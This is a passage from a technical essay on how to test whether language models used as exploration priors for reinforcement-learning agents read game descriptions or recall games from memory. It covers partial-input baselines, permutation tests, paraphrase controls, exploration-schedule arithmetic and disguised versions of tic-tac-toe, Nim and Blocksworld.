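A third possibility is 10, 3, 3 and 2, where the interaction is +6 and the inputs help mainly in combination. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built an extreme case by adding a code word to each sentence in a pair. Code word A in the first sentence and B in the second meant that the second followed from the first, while A and F meant that the sentences contradicted each other. Neither word alone indicated the answer, so a model given one sentence could only guess. A model given both could use the code words to get every answer right without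 understanding either sentence.

A remembered strategy and an action list also help only in combination, which is why Hao and colleagues' name-only runs can't rule out memory.

### What removing text can show

If removing the description lowers the score, and putting irrelevant text of the same length in its place doesn't restore it, something in the description was useful. The model may have reasoned from a rule in the description, or recognised the game from it and recalled a strategy. Perhaps the word "cross" was enough. A lower score is compatible with all of these explanations.

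If the model scores as well with the name alone as with the full prompt, that doesn't prove it ignores the description and plays from memory. Language researchers have had the same argument about partial-input baselines, which are tests that give a model only part of the question.

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) made the method well known. The researchers trained a simple word-based classifier to judge whether one sentence followed from another, but showed it only the second sentence. It still did well, because the people who wrote the sentences had left clues, such as often adding "not" to create a contradiction. Many researchers took such results as evidence that models trained on this data weren't comparing the sentences.

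Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested that inference in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They trained one copy of the language model RoBERTa on both sentences and another on only the second. The two copies got 91% and 70% right, so the first sentence was often unnecessary. They then took examples that a simple model could answer through shortcuts and rewrote the first sentence to change the correct answer. A model that used only the second sentence would have kept its old answers and been wrong. The copy trained on both sentences got 76% to 90% right in five of the six kinds of change, but only 42% in the sixth, where the rewrite made a second sentence that might or might not be true definitely true.

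So the model often did not need the first sentence, but usually used it when it was there. Likewise, a language model that gives good advice from the word "Freeway" alone may still use the description when it is given one. To find out, the researcher has to change what the description says and see whether the advice changes. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) applies this idea to small language models by keeping a passage and question fixed and changing only whether the instruction asks for a correct or an incorrect answer.

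Models can also guess missing parts of a prompt. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve language models the answer choices from exams without the questions. All of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 56% on a test of school science. When three of the models wrote out their reasoning, they often tried to guess the missing question. Among those attempts, the guessed question matched the real one in 83% of cases where the final answer was right and 9% where it was wrong. Balepur and colleagues treat the written reasoning as soft evidence, and they can't rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training.

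A model given only a game's name may recall the rules and then work out a strategy from them. That still counts as recall, because the rules came from its training data. But the model has also done some reasoning, which it could do for a new game if it were given the rules.

A researcher can test for memory more directly with a prompt that can only be answered from memory. Balepur and colleagues (2024) gave four models exam questions with the correct answer printed next to each of the letters A, B, C and D, and asked for the right letter. Only a model that had memorised the test could know which letter that was. The models hardly ever did better than always choosing the most common letter would.

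For Atari games, the equivalent is to give the name without the action list and ask which number means "up". A model that gets many such questions right, across games with different numbering, has learned the controls from its training data. This test only works without the action list, although leaving the list out would spoil a test of the description.

### Removing instructions and equations from control problems

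The experiment most similar to the name-only one is by Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*. They showed language models a trained agent's recent states, actions and rewards and asked, among other things, what the agent would do next. Two of their tasks, MountainCar and Acrobot, are standard practice problems in reinforcement learning, each with three possible actions. In MountainCar, the agent drives a car out of a valley to a flag on the right-hand hill. In Acrobot, it swings the free end of a two-part arm above a certain height. Llama 3 70B, the best of the three models whose averages they list, correctly predicted 87% of the actions in MountainCar and 65% in Acrobot.

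Lu and colleagues then removed the task instructions and left the record of play unchanged. On both problems, most of their measures became significantly worse, so the models were doing more than continuing a pattern in the numbers. But the experiment can't separate the effect of the name from that of the description, because the prompt template names the task in its first line and the MountainCar and Acrobot descriptions name it again. The Acrobot description also credits the researcher who devised the problem. Lu and colleagues don't say whether they kept the first line when they removed the instructions, so the remaining prompt may have had the name alone or neither the name nor the description.

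In MountainCar, they also tried removing only the equations of motion. The models then became worse at predicting both the agent's actions and the car's movements. The equation for the car's speed is

new velocity = velocity + (action − 1) × 0.001 − cos(3 × position) × 0.0025

Action 0 pushes the car left, action 1 does nothing and action 2 pushes it right. The engine changes the car's velocity by at most 0.001 per step, while gravity can change it by up to 0.0025. A careful reader can infer that the engine is too weak to drive the car straight up and that the car has to roll backwards first to gain speed. People who have studied reinforcement learning already know this, because the problem is designed around it.

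Removing the equations is the cleaner of the two tests because the name, the story and the action list can all stay in the prompt. Predictions got worse without the equations, which suggests that the models were getting something from them that they didn't get from memory. No text of equal length replaced the equations, but they were a few dozen words long, so the difference in length probably matters little.

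Both tests measure something slightly different from an action prior, because the models had to predict what a particular agent would do and could see what it had just done. Near the end of a MountainCar episode, the agent accelerates right at every step, so copying its last action would work very well. But the models often suggested accelerating left to avoid overshooting the flag, although driving past it is allowed. A longer record of play made little difference. Lu and colleagues attribute these suggestions to a preference for caution that the models acquired in training.

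GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B also sometimes described action 0 as "no acceleration", although the action list defined it as accelerating to the left. Lu and colleagues suspect that this came from a common-sense assumption that zero means doing nothing, as it does in the Atari games. Putting the action list in every prompt therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. Before comparing the four prompts, a researcher should ask the model what each number does and check the answers against the list.

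## Measuring the action distribution and the learning that follows

To compare prompts, a researcher can score the action distribution that the language model outputs or the return of an agent trained with that distribution. For the name-only prompt, Hao and colleagues reported only the agent's scores.

Researchers should measure the action distribution before the return. Reading and recall both produce an action distribution, so it gives direct evidence about which of them occurred. The return depends on the distribution and on everything else that happens during training. Measuring the distribution also takes far less computation. In LLM-Explorer, one table of probabilities takes two calls to a language model, so a researcher can collect thousands of them, while one return takes a training run of 100,000 to 500,000 steps.

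Still, the action distribution can't replace the return in every game. In *Freeway*, choosing "up" more often is better, but in *Ms. Pac-Man* the distribution doesn't show whether choosing "left" 30% of the time will work better than 25%, so the agent has to play the game to measure the return.

### How far apart two distributions are

A simple measure of the difference between two action distributions p and q is the total variation distance:

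TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|,

where the sum runs over all actions. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no action in common.

For example, one *Freeway* prompt might produce probabilities of (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) for stay, up and down, and another (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). The absolute differences are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.4, and half of that is 0.2. So turning the first distribution into the second means moving 20% of the probability from up to stay and down.

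The distance also limits how much a prompt can affect any single move. If two ε-greedy agents have the same ε and learned values but different priors, their chances of taking any given action differ by at most ε times the distance between the priors. For a distance of 0.2, this limit is 0.2 at the start of training, when ε is 1, and 0.02 once ε has fallen to 0.1.

Total variation doesn't indicate whether a change is an improvement. In *Freeway* without cars, the average wait for the first point is about 39 steps with the distribution (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). Two other distributions are both at a distance of 0.2 from that one, but the wait is 93 steps with (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and 22 steps with (0.1, 0.9, 0). A model that reads the task should move probability to the right action, so the researcher should write down beforehand which action ought to gain probability, and report the change in that probability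 alongside the distance.

Total variation also gives little weight to rare actions. If an action's prior falls from 0.02 to 0, the distance grows by only 0.01, but the agent will never try that action while exploring. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, by contrast, can become infinite when one table contains a zero. The simplest remedy is to report total variation and list any zeros separately.

### Separating the prompt's effect from sampling noise

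A language model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt can produce different tables. If a model writes (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) half the time and (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) the other half, two tables from the same prompt will be 0.2 apart half the time. If we compare one table from each of two different prompts, a distance of 0.2 could therefore be due to chance alone.

The solution is to collect many tables from each prompt and run a permutation test. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, describe one for text outputs that is easy to adapt to action tables.

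The researcher collects 50 tables with the description and 50 without it, averages each set, and calculates the distance between the two averages. Next, a program pools the 100 tables, divides them at random into two new sets of 50, and calculates the distance again. It repeats this B times. If the description has no effect, the original division is just one random division among many, and its distance should look ordinary. The p-value is

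p = (1 + number of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the original) / (1 + B).

If 4 of 999 shuffles match or exceed the original distance, p = 5/1000 = 0.005. A distance this large would rarely arise by chance.

Very small samples can't pass this test. With three tables per prompt, the six tables can be split between the two prompts in 20 ways. Swapping the two groups leaves the distance unchanged, so p can't fall below 2/20 = 0.1. With four tables per prompt, the minimum is 2/70, or about 0.03.

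The test assumes that the tables are independent, so each table needs its own pair of LLM-Explorer calls. If the researcher makes the first call once and the second call 50 times, all 50 tables share one summary. A summary that happened to be good would then look like an effect of the prompt.

Two models can also have the same average but affect learning differently. A model that can't identify which number means "up" might give 0.8 to action 1 half the time and to action 2 the other half. Its average is (0.1, 0.45, 0.45), the same as for a model that always gives those two actions 0.45 each. Early in training, the first model would push an agent strongly in a random direction, while the second wouldn't push it in either direction. Rauba and colleagues avoid relying on averages by comparing outputs in pairs and testing whether pairs from different prompts differ more than pairs from the same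 prompt. A researcher could do the same with the distances between individual tables.

Testing many games also raises the risk of false alarms. At the usual 5% threshold, fifteen games would produce 0.75 false alarms on average. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0033 for fifteen games. With only 199 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.005, so no game could pass, however large the effect. With 999 shuffles, the smallest is 0.001, which is below the corrected threshold.

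### Comparing the effect with a paraphrase

A permutation test can show that two prompts produce different distributions, but any change of wording might do that. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Compared to What?* with 919 medical exam questions. The model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers when they switched the patient's gender and 14.1% when they only paraphrased one sentence. Because the two rates are so close, the first is little evidence that the model is sensitive to gender.

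Repeated sampling alone didn't show whether an edit had more effect than a paraphrase. In a later experiment on medical advice, Yang and colleagues tested 24 combinations of edit, question and model. The edit's effect exceeded sampling noise in 14, but in 12 of those it wasn't significantly larger than a paraphrase's.

The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit under test. On one question, paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens changed 6% of the answers, while those that changed 60% of the tokens changed 14%. Swapping "up" and "down" in the *Freeway* action list changes two words, so the right comparison is a paraphrase that also changes about two words, such as "busy highway filled with" to "crowded highway full of". No harmless edit is as large as removing a whole description, so the nearest equivalent is to reword the description completely.

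Using several wordings of each prompt is also better than drawing many samples from one. If 50 tables come from a single description and 50 from a single irrelevant text, the test compares only those two texts. A stronger design uses ten versions of the description and ten irrelevant texts, and averages the tables for each text. The permutation test then shuffles the twenty texts instead of the individual tables.

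Two more checks from the same experiments carry over to games. To test whether their method could detect a real effect, Yang and colleagues switched the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The smaller of their two models changed 87% of its answers. They also asked about gender after making the patient a year older, which had almost no effect beyond that of a paraphrase. For *Freeway*, the first check could be a prompt stating that only action 2 leads to points, and the second could replace the cars with vans. If the first doesn't change the action distribution, the model isn't using the prompt properly or the measurement is broken.

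Counting only how often the top action changes would miss shifts in probability that leave the top action the same. In a test on short biographies, changing the subject's gender from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" over "nurse" by about 0.5, but barely changed how often the model switched answers. In an action prior, a shift of that size would lower the probability of "up" from 0.80 to 0.71. "Up" would still be the top action, but the agent would explore differently.

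A paraphrase can slightly change the meaning, which makes the comparison stricter than intended. An edit that changes the action distribution no more than a paraphrase does may therefore still have a small real effect.

### When a model states a strategy and doesn't follow it

A model can work out the right strategy in words and then fail to use it, so it may have read the description even if its action distribution doesn't reflect it. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) measured this failure in Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google. The task was a multi-armed bandit, in which a player repeatedly chooses among several buttons with unknown average rewards.

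A standard method for this task is the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm. It values each button at its average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger for buttons the player has rarely tried. The player then presses the button with the highest value. Schmied and colleagues told the model to write out the algorithm, calculate the values and act on them. They ran 64 games of 50 steps and counted a calculation as correct if it gave the right button the highest value.

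| Calculation | Best untried or tried button | Best button among those already tried | Another button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 21.6% | 58.1% | 10.6% |
| Incorrect | 0.6% | 7.2% | 2.0% |

The percentages are shares of all actions. The calculation was correct about 90% of the time in this breakdown, but 87% in the paper's own summary. When the calculation was correct, the model pressed the button it had just identified as best only 24% of the time, and 64% of the time it instead chose the best of the buttons it had already tried.

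This habit is especially harmful in an action prior, whose purpose is to make the agent try things. With ten buttons, the 27B model tried only about 65% of them in 50 steps, and about 25% when it didn't write out its reasoning. When the researchers had every button tried once at the start, the model performed nearly as well as UCB, so it could use information about the buttons fairly well but was bad at collecting it.

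Gemma 2, from 2024, is much weaker than current models, so the gap may be a different size in those. The experiment also asked for a single action, whereas LLM-Explorer asks for a distribution. But LLM-Explorer also separates stating a strategy from acting on it, since one call recommends the strategy and the next produces the probabilities. A researcher should save both outputs and check whether the recommended action gained probability. If the first call recommends moving up but the second gives more probability to "down", the model may have read the task correctly and made its mistake when assigning probabilities.

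A model may also show the opposite mismatch, explaining the rules sensibly but giving a distribution that it would have produced from the game's name alone. The explanation therefore can't replace a test of whether the distribution changes with the description.

### How much of the agent's play comes from the prior

With the settings that Hao and colleagues list, ε falls from 1 to a floor of 0.1, and each step multiplies it by 0.99999. Before it reaches the floor, the expected number of actions drawn from the prior in T steps is

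1 + 0.99999 + 0.99999² + … + 0.99999^(T−1) = (1 − 0.99999^T) / 0.00001.

In a run of 100,000 steps, 0.99999^T is about 0.368, so the sum is about 63,200. About 63% of all actions therefore come from the prior.

In a run of 500,000 steps, ε falls to 0.1 after about 230,000 steps. By then the agent has drawn (1 − 0.1)/0.00001 = 90,000 actions from the prior. It draws 10% of its actions from the prior over the remaining 270,000 steps, which adds 27,000. The total is 117,000 actions, or 23% of the run.

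The prior's share is thus almost three times as large in the shortest runs as in the longest. Hao and colleagues chose each game's run length according to how quickly the reward rose under the original algorithm. A larger gain in one game than in another could therefore come from a shorter run rather than better advice.

The final scores probably include exploratory actions. Hao and colleagues say they recorded scores "at the end of training", and they describe no separate evaluation with exploration turned off. If so, more than a third of the moves in a scored game would come from the prior, because ε is still 0.37 at the end of a 100,000-step run. The code is public, so readers can check this.

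An extreme case shows how misleading such scores could be. A *Freeway* agent that has learned nothing useful might stand still whenever it follows its learned values. With ε at 0.37, no cars, and a prior of 0.8 for "up", it would still cross the road about every 77 steps. With uniform exploration it would need about 1,700 steps, so it would score far lower despite having learned just as little.

Researchers normally score agents during training, and *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) recommends this for Atari games because it shows how performance improves as the agent learns. This suits comparisons between agents that explore in the same way, but here the exploration method is being tested. A researcher should therefore also report the agent's score with exploration turned off and the score from using the prior alone to choose actions.

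With exploration turned off, an agent can score well by memorising one long sequence of moves, because the original Atari emulator contains no randomness. To prevent this, Machado and colleagues introduced "sticky actions", which make the emulator sometimes repeat the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

### The missing baseline

Hao and colleagues compared LLM-Explorer with uniform exploration and two other methods that don't use a language model. NoisyNet adds random noise to the agent's neural network, and random network distillation gives the agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Neither makes the agent favour one action throughout the game, so the comparison doesn't test whether any uneven distribution would have done as well.

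The missing baseline is a fixed, non-uniform action distribution that uses no language model. For *Freeway*, it could give one action a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. The researcher would train a separate set of agents with each action as the most likely one and report all three results. If the agents that favoured "up" matched LLM-Explorer, the language model's only contribution in that game would be picking the right one of three actions.

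*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) included two simple players in the first large set of Atari results. One repeated a single action for the whole game, and the other chose a fixed action 95% of the time and a random one otherwise. The paper reported each player's score with the action that worked best in each game. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, the second player scored 451 points, compared with 108 for random play, 156 for a human beginner and 665 for the best learning agent. The learning agents beat all the simple players in only 40 of 55 games.

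Those players didn't learn, but the baseline proposed here would supply a learning agent's exploratory moves. Picking the best favourite action after seeing the scores gives the baseline an unfair advantage, particularly in games with eighteen actions. A fairer version would choose the favourite in a short trial and count its steps as part of training.

Two variants would show what kind of unevenness helps. The first gives "no operation" a probability of zero and makes all other actions equally likely. In *Freeway* without cars, this alone cuts the average wait for the first point from 630 steps to 420. The second takes the language model's own tables and randomly reassigns the probabilities to different actions, using the same reassignment throughout a run. This keeps the tables equally uneven but removes their connection to the game. If agents do just as well with the reassigned tables,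 neither reading nor recall can explain the benefit.

### What three training runs can show

Hao and colleagues trained three agents for each condition, each with a different random seed, the number that determines a run's random choices. A two-sample t-test compares the difference between two averages with the variation among runs. If both conditions have a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the difference with three runs each is

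s × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 0.82s.

With six runs in total, the test has four degrees of freedom, so a difference is significant at the 5% level only if it exceeds 2.78 standard errors, or about 2.3 standard deviations. In the name-only comparison, the difference would be significant only if the standard deviation across runs were below about 6 points in *Alien* and 25 in *Ms. Pac-Man*. Hao and colleagues show the standard deviations only as shading on graphs.

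Adding runs quickly reduces the observed difference needed for statistical significance. With ten runs per condition, 0.94 standard deviations is enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of one standard deviation, a researcher needs about 17 runs per condition.

The scores fell in all three games when the description was removed, but three falls don't make up for the small number of runs. If removing the description had no effect, each score would be as likely to fall as to rise, so all three would fall one time in eight (½ × ½ × ½).

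The evidence is even weaker because three of the variants that kept the description also scored lower than the full design in all three games.

### Good scores without readable text

Even a large, reliable difference in return can be hard to interpret, because a learning agent can make up for what it doesn't understand. In the clearest example, a text-adventure experiment by Yao and colleagues, agents given meaningless codes slightly outscored agents given the real text.

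The standard agent in that experiment used neural networks to turn each observation and each possible command into a list of numbers, from which it estimated the command's value. In the coded version, Yao and colleagues replaced these lists with fixed random numbers. Even sentences that differed by one word got unrelated codes, so the agent could learn only which codes led to reward. The researchers trained three agents per game for 100,000 steps. In *Pentari*, the coded agent scored 51.9 out of 70, compared with 26.5 for the standard agent. Of the twelve games, the coded agent did worse only in *Zork I*, where it scored 35.5 out of 350 and the standard agent scored 39.4.

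A third version kept the commands readable but cut each observation to the name of the current location. It scored 12% of the maximum on average, compared with 21% for the standard agent. So the agents needed enough information to tell situations apart, but they didn't need to know what the words meant.

Part of the explanation is that the games were nearly always the same from one attempt to the next, which rewards memorisation. But when Yao and colleagues varied the games' random events in a single trial of each game, the coded and standard agents still did equally well, at about 17%. The agents also received a list of valid commands at every step, which removed much of the work that would require language.

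The codes did hurt performance when the game changed. The researchers trained the agents on *Zork I*, then reused their text-processing networks in *Zork III*. After 10,000 steps, a version with extra training to preserve the content of the text scored about 1 point out of 7. The coded agent scored about 0.3, no better than starting afresh, and the standard agent did worse still. Understanding the text helped in a new game, but scores on the original game gave little sign of that understanding.

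*Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* (Gu, Yao and colleagues, 2022), a reply to this work, found that text helps with some difficulties and not with others. It looked at six of the adventures. One difficulty is that the current text often leaves out something the player needs to know, such as where a lantern is. Giving the standard agent an extra code that stood for its location and the latest description of every place it had visited raised the average score from 28% to 36%, so meaningless codes were enough to help with missing information.

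Gu and colleagues then removed the networks that processed the text and left only the codes. The average fell to 21%, and in *Zork I* the score dropped from 51.2 to 4.1. An agent that relies on one code for the whole situation has to start learning again whenever any detail changes, such as a window being open instead of ajar. They conclude that language matters when a game has very many situations and commands, because it lets the agent treat similar ones alike.

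In the reply's own table, the earlier coded agent averaged 34% on the same six games, although it had no access to word meanings. It used separate codes for the observation, the player's possessions and the location, so situations with the same possessions shared a code even when the rest differed. Much of the benefit that the reply credits to language may therefore come from encoding the parts of a situation separately.

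## Disguising a known game, and checking whether the model still recognises it

A prompt with the game's name deleted can still reveal the game through its description, as the *Breakout* prompt did by mentioning a paddle, a ball and coloured bricks. To make recall harder, a researcher can disguise the game by changing its names, symbols or story while keeping its underlying structure.

If a model chooses actions as good in the disguised game as in the original, and doesn't recognise the game, it probably worked them out from the prompt. But models often recognise a game despite the disguise, and a confusing disguise can make a model choose badly even if it never relied on memory.

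### Four levels of disguise

Here is how a prompt could describe *Freeway* at each level:

| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| Name removed | A character crosses a busy road from bottom to top. Cars knock it back. Each crossing earns a point. |
| Symbols replaced | A k moves from q to r. Each m knocks the k back towards q. Reaching r earns a point. |
| Story replaced | A diver swims from the seabed to the surface. Jellyfish push the diver back down. Each arrival at the surface earns a point. |
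| Rules restated | A counter starts at 0. Some values are blocked at times, and landing on one lowers the counter. Reaching 20 earns a point and resets it. |

The action list has to change to match. In the last version, for example, action 1 adds one to the counter and action 2 subtracts one.

The diver story hides the road, but everyday knowledge about divers still suggests going up. Replacing the words with letters removes that hint, although a model may still recognise the pattern of the rules. The counter version is probably the hardest to identify as *Freeway*, but it is also very easy to play, since adding one is the obvious way to get from 0 to 20.

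A disguise preserves the structure of a game if every state s has a counterpart f(s), every action a has a counterpart g(a), and corresponding actions have the same rewards and the same chances of leading to corresponding states:

P(f(s′) | f(s), g(a)) = P(s′ | s, a).

The best action in one version then corresponds to the best action in the other, so a researcher can translate the disguised game's prior back into the original actions and measure its total variation distance from the original game's prior. A large distance could mean that the model could no longer retrieve a memorised strategy, or just that the new wording made the task harder.

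### Tic-tac-toe as a game about numbers

In one well-known disguise of tic-tac-toe, two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that sum to 15 wins. The numbers fit into a magic square, in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15:

| 2 | 7 | 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **9** | **5** | **1** |
| **4** | **3** | **8** |

Exactly eight sets of three different numbers from 1 to 9 sum to 15, and they are the rows, columns and diagonals of the 3×3 magic square. Claiming a number is therefore the same as marking its cell in tic-tac-toe.

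Suppose the first player takes 5 and the second takes 7. The first player takes 2, which threatens to win with 8, so the second player has to take 8. The first player then takes 4 and can now win with either 9 (2 + 4 + 9) or 6 (4 + 5 + 6). The second player can't take both. A tic-tac-toe player would call this a fork and could find it by drawing the grid. Someone who had never heard of tic-tac-toe could find it by adding, so the correct moves alone don't show which method a player used.

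Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, tested nine language models on tic-tac-toe and four disguised versions:

- *Hidden* keeps the grid but leaves out the name and replaces X and O with B and W.
- *Magic Square* is the game of claiming numbers that sum to 15.
- *Magic Square +5* adds 5 to every number, so players choose from 6 to 14 and need a total of 30.
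- *Story* has players cross a river of width 15 in exactly three jumps, claiming each jump length from 1 to 9 before the opponent does.

Each model played 100 games of each version against a program that searches every continuation and never makes a mistake. The model moved first in half of the games. A move counted as optimal if the program could have chosen it. Rada and Lisý left out positions in which every legal move was equally good. The table gives the percentage of optimal moves, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

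| Model | Ordinary | Hidden | Magic Square | Magic Square +5 | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0 (82.8–91.8) | 87.1 (81.7–91.1) | 88.8 (83.7–92.5) | 78.5 (71.8–84.0) | 84.4 (78.6–88.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 (91.8–97.7) | 95.0 (91.0–97.2) | 99.1 (96.6–99.7) | 99.1 (96.6–99.7) | 70.3 (63.5–76.3) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1 (85.3–93.5) | 88.7 (83.7–92.4) | 90.1 (85.3–93.5) | 77.9 (71.6–83.2) | 83.5 (77.7–88.0) |
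| GPT-5 mini | 92.2 (87.8–95.2) | 92.3 (87.8–95.2) | 96.7 (93.4–98.4) | 97.1 (93.9–98.7) | 95.3 (91.6–97.4) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5 (97.4–99.9) | 100 (98.3–100) | 100 (98.3–100) | 99.5 (97.4–99.9) | 100 (98.3–100) |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9 (90.9–97.2) | 95.6 (91.8–97.7) | 100 (98.2–100) | 98.6 (96.0–99.5) | 72.1 (65.6–77.9) |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 (95.2–99.3) | 97.1 (93.9–98.7) | 100 (98.3–100) | 99.5 (97.5–99.9) | 99.1 (96.7–99.7) |
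| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (98.3–100) | 100 (98.3–100) | 100 (98.3–100) | 100 (98.3–100) | 100 (98.3–100) |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7 (92.0–97.7) | 98.2 (95.4–99.3) | 100 (98.3–100) | 93.7 (89.2–96.3) | 95.9 (92.4–97.8) |

Five of the nine models never scored more than 2 points below their ordinary result. The large drops affected different models in different versions. GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS got worse at Magic Square +5, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5 got much worse at the river story. If all the models had been relying on memorised grid positions, the disguises should have hurt them more consistently.

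Every model did at least as well on Magic Square as on ordinary tic-tac-toe. Rada and Lisý suggest that the models had seen this puzzle before. If so, even completely restating a game's rules doesn't guarantee that the result is unfamiliar. Adding 5 to each number makes the puzzle less familiar with almost no extra work for the researcher.

### What naming the game does and doesn't show

Rada and Lisý also counted how often summaries of each model's reasoning named tic-tac-toe. They had about 400 reasoning traces for each combination of model and disguise, so each percentage is accurate to within about 5 points.

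| Model | Hidden | Magic Square | Magic Square +5 | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 83.0 | 93.1 | 42.4 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 99.8 | 92.2 | 25.6 | 18.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 94.4 | 95.1 | 53.9 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 36.4 | 58.8 | 58.1 | 85.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.1 | 83.1 | 41.4 | 75.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 100 | 99.6 | 63.3 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.4 | 58.0 | 43.5 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.6 | 99.3 | 82.7 | 97.8 |
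| GLM-5.2 | 42.2 | 91.0 | 27.7 | 76.4 |

These rates are a lower bound on recognition, as Rada and Lisý point out, because a model can recognise a game without mentioning it. A summary may also omit something that the full reasoning contained. GPT-5 mini named tic-tac-toe in 86% of the river traces but only 36% of the Hidden ones, although Hidden is still a game of three in a row on a three-by-three grid. The model probably named it more often in the river traces because it had to translate that game into a grid, which Hidden already has, and not because the river game was easier to recognise.

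The most informative case is Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on Magic Square +5. It named tic-tac-toe in only 26% of its traces, yet 99% of its moves were optimal. The width of the confidence interval implies about 220 scored moves, about two of them mistakes. The model named the game in at most about 120 traces. Even if all of those were for scored moves, about 100 scored moves remain where it didn't name the game, and it made no more than two mistakes in them.

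Rada and Lisý take this as evidence that the model reasoned about the position when choosing its moves. This is plausible because tic-tac-toe is small enough to play well by checking for threats, and the model wrote about 5,800 tokens per move. But the model may have recognised tic-tac-toe without saying so, or subtracted 5 from every number and recalled the magic-square puzzle without mentioning tic-tac-toe.

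High naming rates don't prove that a model recalls moves either. It may name tic-tac-toe, draw the grid, and then work out where the threats are. In the Hidden version, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named the game nearly every time but made more mistakes than in Magic Square +5. Connect Four has an extensive literature, yet GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each lost all ten of their games under the standard rules against an imperfect search program. Recognising a game therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can recall good moves for it.

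The disguises also made the models write more. GPT-5 nano averaged 7,248 tokens per move in ordinary tic-tac-toe and 15,518 in the river story, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's average rose from 876 to 2,172. The extra text could be a translation into tic-tac-toe or a direct analysis of the new rules. A researcher testing a disguise should avoid a tight limit on output length, which could cut off either process and lower the score.

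### Nim and a strategy that fits in one rule

In an appendix, Rada and Lisý repeat the experiment with Nim, starting with piles of 1, 3, 5 and 7 stones. Players take turns removing any number of stones from one pile, and in this variant the player who takes the last stone loses.

The winning strategy is to leave a Nim-sum of zero after each move, until a move would leave only piles of one stone. In binary, the starting piles are 001, 011, 101 and 111. Each column contains an even number of 1s, so the Nim-sum is already zero, and the player who moves first loses against perfect play.

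The first disguise turns piles into light bulbs and stones into levels of brightness. The second has players add stones until the piles reach fixed sizes. In the third, four characters flee across a grid from an advancing danger. All three keep the original game's possible moves and outcomes.

Most models still played close to optimally. Adding stones caused the largest falls in the share of optimal moves, from 98.0% to 91.7% for GPT-OSS, 99.3% to 96.1% for GPT-5 mini, and 100% to 95.4% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Naming rates were generally high. The lowest were 75.7% for GPT-5.4 and 71.3% for GLM-5.2, both in the version with added stones, but 100% of GPT-5.4's moves and 99.2% of GLM-5.2's were still optimal.

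Rada and Lisý again take good play without naming the game as a sign of reasoning. But memory is a more likely source of the strategy in Nim than in tic-tac-toe, because the Nim-sum rule is short, famous and hard to invent on the spot. A model that recognises the light bulbs as Nim could recall the rule and apply it to the brightness of each bulb, so it would need to read only the position from the task. There are only 384 possible combinations of pile sizes, though, so a model could also find many of the moves by looking ahead.

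### Disguised planning problems

Researchers have studied disguise most thoroughly in Blocksworld, a standard planning problem in which a program rearranges stacks of labelled blocks, one block at a time. Mystery Blocksworld keeps the rules but gives actions and relations unrelated names. For example, "pick up" becomes "attack", and "is on top of" becomes "craves".

Older models nearly always failed this version, but *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) found that the best results have improved a great deal. The study used 360 new problems, 45 from each of eight planning domains. It replaced every name with a random string and used a program to check the plans.

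| Model | All problems, ordinary | All problems, disguised | Blocksworld, ordinary | Blocksworld, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning consistently identified four of the disguised domains: Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport. It never identified the other four. The number of problems it solved fell by 7 in each group, from 104 to 97 in the identified domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If its success depended on recognising the domain, it should have lost more in the unidentified ones. The domains differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean comparison, but recognition made no obvious difference.

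*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) used the deepest disguise, restating Blocksworld as a problem about rewriting an abstract graph, with no mention of blocks or towers. In one test, Gemini 3 Pro had to collect blocks from many towers and stack them. It produced the shortest possible plans for problems with more than 100 target blocks when the wording was ordinary. With the graph wording, it still found the shortest plans when it succeeded, but it began to fail at around 90 target blocks and failed consistently after 150.

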